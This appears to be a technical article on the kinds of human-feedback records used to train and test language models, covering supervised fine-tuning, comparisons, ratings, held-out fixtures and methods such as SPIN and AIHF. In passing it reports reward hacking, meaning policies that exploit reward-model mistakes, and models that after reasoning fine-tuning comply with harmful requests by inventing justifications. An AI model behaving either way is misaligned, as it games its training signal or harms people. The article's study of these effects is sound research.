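# Demonstrations, Ratings, Comparisons and Held-Out Test Inputs in Human-Feedback Data for Language Models

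## The four kinds of record and what each one says

Human feedback on language models consists of people's judgements about text a model has written or ought to write. Developers use these judgements to turn a model that can continue any text into an assistant that answers questions, and afterwards to check how well the assistant does. A person can write out a good answer, score an existing answer, or pick the better of two answers. Developers also reserve some inputs only for testing. These four kinds of record support different conclusions, and a method built for one can fail without an obvious error on another. Yet the files look much alike, often down to the column names, and common software converts some kinds into others with a line of code.

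### Language models, policies and reward models

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any run of tokens it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

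Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. The software generates text by drawing one token after another from these probabilities.

Researchers also call this model a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn a reward. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt $x$ (the input, including earlier turns of the conversation) and the action is the answer $y$, so researchers write the policy as $\pi(y\mid x)$. Training the policy shifts probability from some answers to others.

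A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, meant to be higher for answers that people like better. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often build one by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model, which produces the token probabilities, with a layer that produces one score. Further training on human feedback then fits that score to people's judgements.

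Training with human feedback usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to reproduce approved answers. This teaches the model to follow instructions, but good answers are expensive to write, and there is seldom a single correct text for qualities such as tone or politeness. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in reward modelling annotators compare answers and developers train a reward model to predict the results. In policy optimisation, the language model, now called the policy, generates new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a fixed copy saved after SFT, because without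 it the policy tends to produce answers that score well due to the reward model's mistakes.

Developers don't always need to train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, and where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, the program can supply the reward. Whichever method developers use, each stage of training needs records in a particular format.

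### One customer, four records

An invented shop accepts returns of opened headsets within 14 days. Its assistant runs on a language model, and every prompt includes the return rule. On day 20 a customer writes: "I opened the headset and I don't like it. Can I still send it back for a refund?"

The model produces two answers. Answer A is correct but curt: "No. Opened headsets, 14 days. You're on day 20." Answer B is friendly and wrong: "Thanks so much for getting in touch! Of course, just pop it in the post and we'll refund you in full." A staff member then writes Answer C: "I'm sorry the headset didn't suit you. We take back opened headsets for 14 days, and today is day 20, so I can't offer a refund."

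The shop can make a demonstration, a pointwise rating and a pairwise preference from this material. The fixture needs a different prompt, so the shop invents a customer who opened a headset and asks about returning it on day 9.

| Record | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Prompt | Return rule and the day-20 question |
| | Approved answer | Answer C |
| Pointwise rating | Prompt | Return rule and the day-20 question |
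| | Answer | Answer A |
| | Score | 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Pairwise preference | Prompt | Return rule and the day-20 question |
| | Chosen answer | Answer A |
| | Rejected answer | Answer B |
| Held-out fixture | Prompt | Return rule and the day-9 question |
| | Reference answer | "Yes, you can return it. You have until day 14." |
| | Scoring rule | Pass if the answer accepts the return and gives no wrong deadline |
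| | Permitted use | Evaluation only |

A person who writes a demonstration is in effect telling the model to answer like this. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact tokens in Answer C, but the record doesn't mark which of them matter. The refusal and the date are essential, the apology is a courtesy, and "didn't suit you" could have been worded differently. The record also doesn't include a judgment of Answers A and B, or show that a dozen other polite refusals would have done as well. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, classifies demonstrations as "prescriptive" feedback, along with edits, where a person corrects an existing answer. If the staff member had produced Answer C by rewriting Answer A, the shop could keep both texts and would have a comparison as well.

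A rating is a score for how good one answer is. The 4 for Answer A places it in the middle of the scale, and in principle the shop can set that 4 beside the score of an answer about a broken keyboard, which it cannot do with a bare comparison. But the labeller has not supplied a better answer or explained why Answer A fell three points short. Scoring each quality separately would give part of the reason. Answer A might get 7 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and Answer B the reverse. Thumbs up and thumbs down are also ratings, on a scale with two steps. The weakness of all such scores is that people use the scale differently, so one person may give a 4 where another would give a 5. The same survey describes ratings as more subjective and noisier than rankings, since annotators use the numbers inconsistently, drift towards the middle, and react to the order in which they see the answers.

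A comparison records much less, only that the labeller judged Answer A better than Answer B. It does not record how much better or why. In the headset case, the choice is between accuracy and warmth, and the survey finds binary preferences ambiguous when they involve this sort of trade-off. A comparison also does not record how good either answer is on its own. Liu and colleagues note that, under the standard model of such data, only differences between rewards can be estimated from pairs. A reward model that gives Answer A a 6 and Answer B a 5 fits the comparison exactly as well as one that gives them −6 and −7.

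A chosen answer may therefore be bad. If the labeller had compared Answer B with an Answer D that promised a refund and a free second headset, Answer B would probably have won and been recorded as "chosen" despite its false promise. Nor does "rejected" reliably indicate poor quality, since Answer A is accurate but would lose to Answer C. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chosen answer in real datasets is often only the better of the answers shown, and in some comparisons every answer is wrong. Models can still learn from such pairs if the labels are sound, because the training signal comes from the difference between the answers.

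A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not why, so a reader has to guess the reason. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. A user asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. The correct name probably decided it, but the label would be the same if the user had liked the caution or the fuller sentence instead.

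A comparison is easy to mistake for a rating in somebody else's data because both can be stored as a single integer, but a comparison describes a relation between two answers. Lambert describes a common five-point scale on which 1 means that the first answer is much better, 3 means a tie and 5 means that the second is much better. A 4 on this scale means that the second answer is somewhat better, while the 4 in the shop's rating means that Answer A is fair. An early Anthropic interface used eight points, which ruled out ties. To train its reward model, Anthropic, like others, reduced the scale to a better-or-worse label, which discarded the rough strength of preference that labellers had given.

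### A fixture is a use, not a format

Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons differ in the shape of the label. A record is a fixture because of how people use it, and its label can have any of those shapes. The day-9 fixture holds a reference answer, so without its last two fields it would look the same as a demonstration. Another fixture might hold only a prompt and a scoring rule. A third might hold two answers and a human verdict, which developers need when they test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher.

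If an engineer copies the day-9 row into the training file, it stops being a fixture, because a good result on it could then come from the model having memorised the reference answer. Deleting the row from the training file later does not fix this for a model that has already trained on it, though the row could still be used to test a different model that never did. The need to keep training and test prompts apart is also why the shop did not build its fixture on the day-20 question. A model fine-tuned on Answer C should refuse that refund, and a correct refusal would not show whether it had learned to apply the 14-day rule or just to refuse headset refunds. The day-9 customer is entitled to a refund, so a model that had only learned to refuse would get that case wrong.

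The word "fixture" comes from software testing. According to *About fixtures*, part of the manual for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, a fixture provides "a defined, reliable and consistent context for the tests", and that context may be a dataset. The terms "held-out prompts" and "test set" are more common in papers on language models, but "fixture" covers everything a repeatable test needs, including both the prompt and the scoring materials.

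The screen on which people give feedback also doesn't show whether their answers will be used for training or evaluation. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and Lambert notes that a company may train on these clicks or may use them only to see which of two models does better. Training software can also accept the same kind of record for either use. TRL, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face for training language models after pretraining, lets a developer supply one dataset for training and another for evaluation. For the library's trainer on good/bad labels, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* specifies that the evaluation data must meet the same requirements as the training data. The two datasets have the same columns, and the software distinguishes them only by the argument to which the developer assigns each one.

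### The records in InstructGPT and in TRL

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, used all four kinds of record. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce the feedback and used it to fine-tune the language model GPT-3, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The supervised fine-tuning data contained 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations. Contractors wrote 11,295 of these prompts, and OpenAI customers submitted the other 1,430. The team needed contractors to write an initial supply because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The prompts are also less varied than the total suggests. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team generated multiple training items from it by sampling different sets of the examples.

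The comparisons came from rankings. For each of 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 of them from customers, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so there are about an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. A further 31,144 customer prompts, used for reinforcement learning, had no human labels. These prompts supplied only requests; the policy generated the answers and the reward model scored them.

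Contractors also rated each answer. The labelling screen first showed the answers one at a time, and the contractor scored each one's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked the answers to that prompt against each other, and was encouraged to declare a tie where two seemed about equally good. Ouyang and colleagues list the 1–7 scores among their metadata and report them in some of their evaluations, but the reward model's loss function uses only the rankings.

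The team reserved 3,196 prompts for testing and excluded from the training data any customer whose prompts it used for evaluation. For its main measure, labellers compared each model's answer with that of a baseline, the largest model after supervised fine-tuning only. Each test record here is a prompt plus a scoring procedure, which consists of a baseline answer, a labeller and a set of instructions.

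Ouyang and colleagues told contractors labelling training data to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, and suggested deciding borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A training comparison and an evaluation comparison could therefore have the same fields but rest on different criteria. Under the same instructions, any two training contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so a comparison of Answers A and B is evidence of what one person preferred under one set of instructions.

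The TRL library sorts data in a similar way today. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, developers download it 3 million times a month, so its names for dataset types are close to a common vocabulary. The table compares the types in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* with the InstructGPT data.

| Record | InstructGPT (2022) | TRL dataset type | TRL fields | TRL trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
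| Demonstration | 12,725 prompts with written answers | Prompt-completion | `prompt`, `completion` | `SFTTrainer` |
| Pointwise rating | 1–7 scores, kept as metadata | Unpaired preference | `prompt`, `completion`, `label` (true or false) | `KTOTrainer` |
| Pairwise preference | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | Preference | `prompt`, `chosen`, `rejected` | `RewardTrainer`, `DPOTrainer` |
| Unlabelled prompt | 31,144 prompts | Prompt-only | `prompt` | `GRPOTrainer`, `RLOOTrainer` |
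| Held-out fixture | 3,196 test prompts | None of its own | Those of the type it borrows | None; evaluation only |

The trainers in the fourth row run reinforcement learning, and the demonstration trainer also accepts the prompt and answer joined in a single block of text. Another type, stepwise supervision, labels each step of a worked solution true or false. The name "unpaired preference" is unfortunate because the record is a rating with two possible values and involves no comparison between answers. TRL has no standard type for a score such as 4 out of 7, so a developer with the shop's rating would first have to decide whether a 4 counts as good.

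Hugging Face also publishes recipes for converting one type of dataset into another. A preference dataset can be converted into demonstrations (by deleting the rejected answer and renaming the chosen one), good/bad labels, or prompts alone. There is no recipe for converting demonstrations into preferences, because demonstrations don't include a rejected answer.

Some existing conversions add a claim that no labeller made. Splitting a pair into good/bad labels marks every chosen answer as good and every rejected one as bad. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that chosen and rejected answers "can be both good or bad" and advises checking each answer's absolute quality first, for instance with a reward model, but its `KTOTrainer` splits any pairs it is given automatically. The split does no harm in Hugging Face's own example, where the sky is blue in the chosen answer and green in the rejected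 one, or in the shop's comparison of Answers A and B. If the labeller had compared Answers A and C instead, the software would have marked Answer A as bad even though it is accurate. Answer B beat the still more generous Answer D in another pair, and the recipe for demonstrations would turn that pair into an approved answer that promises the day-20 customer a refund.

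## How demonstrations train a model

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on a far smaller set of texts.

### The loss, token by token

The training software feeds the model a prompt followed by its approved answer. At each position in the answer, the software looks up the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. The loss for one demonstration is

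$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, $T$ is the answer's length and the logarithm is natural. The sum starts at the first token of the answer. The prompt therefore influences every prediction but adds nothing to the loss, which is the usual arrangement and the one in Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. If the shop's software counted the prompt tokens too, it would also be training the model to write return rules and customers' complaints.

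Suppose an approved answer has three tokens, to which the model currently gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Token | Probability $p$ | Loss, $-\log p$ | Upward push, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Whole answer | 0.09 | 2.41 | |

The last column shows which token the update changes most. The model gives each candidate token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes the approved token's score up with a strength of $1-p$, so the push is strongest for the second token and very weak for the third. All positions share the same parameters, so a push at one token also shifts the others somewhat.

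The loss over a whole dataset is lowest when the model produces answers in the same proportions as the data (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*). If three in four of the shop's demonstrations for the day-20 question open with an apology, a perfectly fitted model opens its answer to that question with an apology three times in four.

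### How an answer becomes approved

An expert can write the answer from scratch, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Only this method reliably adds facts or reasoning the model would never have produced. It also adds the writer's habits and mistakes, and the phrasing may be improbable under the model.

A reviewer can instead edit the model's own draft. If the shop's staff member keeps Answer B's greeting and replaces the false promise, the model already assigns high probability to most of the tokens, so most of the loss comes from the correction. The edited answer stays close to the model's style, but editors tend to fix what stands out and can miss an omission or a plausible error.

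The cheapest way to collect demonstrations at scale is to sample answers from a model and keep those that a reviewer or program accepts, which researchers call rejection sampling. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, generated up to 128 answers to each mathematics question and kept one with the correct result. Sampled answers match the style of the model being trained most closely when they come from that same model. Their quality depends on the check, and checking only the final number lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Questions that the model never gets right drop out of the dataset.

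Human-written demonstrations are not always good. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics questions with different sets of answers. One set consisted of short human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. Another consisted of program-checked answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The team trained on the checked answers both with and without the long reasoning trace that preceded each one.

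| Training answers | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human-written, mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Checked model answers, no trace | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Checked model answers with trace | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

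The human-written solutions made the model worse even at mathematics. Ren and colleagues attribute this to quality, but Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, so a style closer to that model's own may also have helped.

Hou and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of matching style, because both of their sets of answers passed the same check. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers either from the stronger Qwen3-14B or from a version of the 7-billion-parameter model itself trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Mathematics scores were similar, but the RL version's answers gave a better average on twelve tests outside mathematics. A mixture with 30% of its answers from the stronger model did better still. Results varied widely between tests, however. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the RL version's answers led to a score of 19.4 and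 the stronger model's to 1.1, well below what guessing would achieve. Part of that gap probably arose because the scoring program could not read the form of some answers. On another test, BBH, the stronger model's answers led to the higher score, 42.1 compared with 33.8.

### What the loss leaves out

Training on a demonstration lowers the score of every alternative token with a strength equal to that token's current probability. The loss can't single out a bad answer, because a demonstration doesn't contain one. Suppose that in Answer C's last clause, "so I can't offer a refund", the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.2, "won't" 0.5 and "can" 0.3. The update pushes "won't" down with a strength of 0.5 and "can" with a strength of only 0.3, even though "won't" is a harmless synonym and "can" reverses the meaning.

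Every token in the answer also has the same weight in the sum. If the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.2 and "14" a probability of 0.9, the update's push to raise the probability of "sorry" is eight times as strong as its push to raise that of "14". That is reasonable if the model has already learned the deadline. But a model that gets only the deadline wrong can still have a low average loss, because the token that matters most is averaged with thirty polite ones.

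Mistakes can also compound. In training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own, including any errors. If a model has a 1% chance at each token of straying from what the demonstrations cover, it has a 63% chance of straying at least once in a 100-token answer. The shop's demonstrations show how to continue after "I'm sorry", but none shows how to recover after "Of course", so a model that opens with "Of course" may go on to promise a refund. Training on the model's own attempts helps with this. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that such training can beat learning from an expert's recordings, even when the same expert supervises both.

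The last limit is that training can't improve a model further once it matches the demonstrations perfectly, because the loss rewards resemblance to them. Adding more demonstrations doesn't overcome this limit if they are of the wrong kind. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the team's own model, trained on some 13,000 demonstrations, 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks with short, easily scored answers, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. Labellers preferred InstructGPT, which was also trained on comparisons, to the same demonstration-trained model 73.4% of the time.

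### Overfitting that people preferred

Developers usually track the loss on held-out demonstrations and stop training when it starts to rise, because a rise suggests that the model is memorising its training set. Ouyang and colleagues saw this loss rise after one epoch, or pass through the data, but they trained for 16 epochs because further training improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings from people. They chose the final models by reward score, which had predicted human preference better than held-out loss did.

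The two measures can diverge because the validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to one particular answer. If a model learns a good refusal that is worded differently from the one a contractor wrote, its loss on the contractor's text rises, even though a customer would be just as happy with either refusal.

Ren and colleagues found a related benefit from repetition. With the same number of updates and examples per update, eight passes over 2,500 long worked solutions led to higher scores than one pass over 20,000: 61.7% versus 48.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and 59.9% versus 46.8% on graduate-level science. But sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores in most areas, including the mathematics the model was training on.

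### Reference model, zero point and opponent

Demonstrations remain useful after fine-tuning, partly because they are used to train the reference model for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate model for this purpose on two epochs of demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. They started reinforcement learning from this model and kept a fixed copy as the reference. To limit drift from the reference, they subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward, equal to 0.02 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. An answer that the policy had made ten times as likely as the reference model did would lose about 0.05 from its reward.

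They also used demonstrations to set the zero of the reward scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the team could add any constant to every reward. They chose the constant that gave the contractors' demonstrations a mean score of 0. If the shop's demonstrations averaged 5.5 on the raw scale, an answer with a raw score of 6 would become +0.5, meaning the reward model scores it slightly higher than the average demonstration.

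A more ambitious use turns demonstrations into comparisons without asking anyone to compare. In Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), Chen and colleagues take a fine-tuned model, have it answer the prompts in its own training set, and pair each approved answer $y$ with the model's answer $y'$. The approved answer counts as chosen and the model's as rejected. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

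Here $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\lambda$ sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69. It falls as the new model raises the probability of the approved answer relative to that of the answer $\pi_t$ wrote. At the end of the round, the new model replaces $\pi_t$ and generates the rejected answers for the next round. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for this kind of training, notes that the loss is the same as that of DPO.

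Nobody has judged these pairs. SPIN assumes that the model's answer is worse, and Chen and colleagues justify this by a persistent gap in quality they observed. In their example, the dataset's answer to a question about commuting in Southampton admits to having no current data, while the fine-tuned model gives exact percentages that it seems to have invented. The assumption becomes weaker as the model improves. If the model's refusal to the day-20 customer is as accurate as Answer C and warmer, SPIN still marks it as rejected. According to the team's analysis, an ideal update raises the probability of answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's output and lowers the probability of those that are less common, regardless of their quality.

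The gap was evidently real at the start of the experiment. The team began with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 of its prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, gaining 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and less in each later round. Two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset added no more than about one point. SPIN also matched a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues describe their approved answers as human, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the ceiling in this experiment was set by another language model.

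### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

Developers also turn comparisons into demonstrations by fine-tuning on the chosen answers and discarding the rejected ones. This treats an answer that was only judged better than another as if it had been approved. Answer B could become a demonstration this way after beating Answer D. Training would then raise the probability of every token in B's false promise, just as it would for an expert's answer.

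Training on the preferred answer from each pair works well enough when most pairs contain at least one acceptable answer. Rejection sampling with a correctness check can discard all 128 attempts at a question, whereas a comparison always produces a winner, even if both answers are bad. Requiring the winner to meet a minimum rating or pass a check would restore an absolute standard.

Keeping only correct demonstrations does not always give the best results, at least for long reasoning. When Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results to a fine-tuning set of about 39,000 correct ones, performance outside mathematics improved. They suggest that the failed attempts still contain many correct intermediate steps. A wrong refund decision in a two-sentence reply has no such steps, so the finding does not give the shop a reason to train on Answer B.

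### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

In the standard sequence of training stages, the reward model never trains on the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes information. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for one reward function that explains both kinds of data:

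$$\max_\theta\; w\,L_1(\pi_\theta)+L_2(R_\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi L_3(\pi;R_\theta)$$

$L_1$ measures how probable the demonstrations are under the policy, $L_2$ measures how well the reward $R_\theta$ predicts the comparisons, and $w$ sets their relative weight. $L_3$ is the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximizes $L_3$ for the current reward.

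Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy under the current reward. In the second, the policy generates answers, and training updates the reward model to score demonstrations higher relative to those answers, and chosen answers higher relative to rejected ones. Like SPIN, the demonstration part of this update assumes that the model's own answers should score lower than the demonstrations.

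Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two equally good answers. A hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, and ten comparisons favour the first by 6 to 4. The standard sequence starts with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, then applies a reward learned from the ten comparisons alone, which raises the first answer to 0.6. AIHF pools the evidence and gives the first answer $(50+6)/(100+10)$, or about 0.51. Pooling also avoids counting agreement twice. If both sources favoured the first answer by 80 to 20, the standard sequence would square the 4-to-1 odds and give it a probability of 0.94, while AIHF would stay at 0.8. The calculation treats an answer's share of the demonstrations as a measure of its quality, which is a strong assumption when a handful of contractors with similar habits wrote all of them.

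In the smaller experiments, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. An independent reward model gave AIHF's answers an average score of 1.17, against 0.71 for the standard sequence. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so AIHF's advantage was larger with fewer comparisons. The demonstrations were preferred answers from Anthropic's comparison data. The experiment therefore shows a gain from reusing some comparison data as demonstrations, but provides little evidence about answers written by experts.

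A larger test took 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,100 comparisons from a separate source. The average score over six benchmarks was 59.46% for the starting model, 60.35% for SPIN, 63.19% for DPO and 64.75% for AIHF. A much simpler variant, which adds the supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss, reached 64.29%. Most of the improvement over DPO thus came from training on demonstrations alongside comparisons, and the alternating procedure added less than half a point. Li and colleagues also list a score of 61.68% for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the model they list, zephyr-7b-beta, was trained with DPO according to Chen and colleagues. The larger test therefore lacks a true comparison with the standard sequence.

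### Generalising and forgetting, compared with reinforcement learning

In 2025 Chu and colleagues published a much-cited comparison titled "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Later researchers traced a good part of this difference in generalization to the data and the length of training. Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics with reasoning traces and found the same weak transfer to other tasks after one epoch. As they continued to eight epochs, scores in coding, science and instruction following first dipped and then rose above those of the base model. The recovery depended on the model's ability. With the same data, a 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse and kept writing long answers.

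The same training made the models less safe, although none of the training questions concerned safety. The models complied with harmful requests more often, in many cases after reasoning that the request had a justification, such as an educational purpose. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning traces, 31.0% after training on the same answers without traces, and 6.3% for the base model.

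Hou and colleagues asked whether earlier comparisons had given supervised fine-tuning enough data. In their experiments, reinforcement learning saw eight answers per question, while supervised fine-tuning saw one. Reinforcement learning raised the average score outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per question fell short of that. Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning saw nearly closed the gap, and fine-tuning on as many answers in total, including wrong ones, closed it. One reason may be that larger datasets contain more of the rare solution methods, which the fine-tuned models then used on other kinds of question. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of answers led to a higher score than reinforcement learning, but 90% of those answers came from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained.

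The two methods also work well in sequence. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model sometimes produces, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that it often stalls on hard problems without good demonstrations to start from. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which several methods seemed to beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Some of those gains came from bugs in the training software, and after the researchers fixed the bugs, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best.

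A model can learn a new task well and still forget old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among versions equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than the others. The best predictor of forgetting was how much the new model's probabilities on the new task differed from the old model's, measured by KL divergence. This accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-classification test.

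The source of the answers affects this distance. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and two correct answers 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers changes the probabilities of the two correct answers to 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original. Matching an expert who always writes the less likely correct answer moves the model to a KL divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original.

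They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains against wrong answers, and this is apparently not the reason. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the image test, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

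Accepted samples have to be replaced during training, though, because they stop being on-policy as the model changes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting after fine-tuning on answers sampled once from the initial model, and less when the model wrote a new set at the start of each epoch. Expert demonstrations can also be used for on-policy training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of the model sees the demonstration and supervises answers written by the copy being trained. This reduces forgetting without a reward function.

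## How scores on single answers are used

A demonstration only gives the model an answer to copy, but people can also use a rating to record how poor an answer is, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### From a click to a training target

Many ratings are a single click or number, such as a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 5. Some projects ask for separate scores on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Others write a rubric, a checklist of yes/no criteria for a particular prompt, and add up the points for the criteria an answer meets.

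Developers mostly use these labels to train a reward model, although a method called KTO trains the policy on good/bad labels directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give squared error as the typical loss for scores on a scale and binary cross-entropy for labels with two values:

$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\big(r_\theta(x,y)-s\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{CE}}=-z\log r_\theta(x,y)-(1-z)\log\big(1-r_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

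Here $s$ is the rater's score, and $z$ is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. In the second formula, the model's output is a probability. A model trained with squared error is a regression reward model.

Developers often rescale scores before training a reward model on them. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) converts 1–5 ratings of generated images by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the range, so a 4 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If the reward model predicts 0.60 for that image, the loss is the squared error, 0.15² = 0.0225. Training raises the prediction towards 0.75 but no further, since a prediction of 0.90 would give the same loss as 0.60. With a thumbs up, a prediction of 0.60 gives a loss of −ln 0.60 = 0.51, and the loss keeps falling until the model predicts 1.

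The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the scores. If one rater gives an answer 5 and another gives it 1, the best prediction is 3, the same as for an answer that both raters scored 3. A single predicted score therefore can't distinguish a divisive answer from a mediocre one. *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, also trains the reward model on the distribution of scores, which can preserve the difference.

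### Five scores per answer in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) describes a public dataset of 21,362 rated answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and most answers came from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, using a written description of each level.

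| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does all the user wanted | 0.465 | 0.791 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | Wholly wrong | Accurate and complete | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | Words a child would know | An expert's vocabulary | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.55 |
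| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long and detailed | 0.342 | 0.548 | −0.40 |

The agreement figures use a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. This version penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

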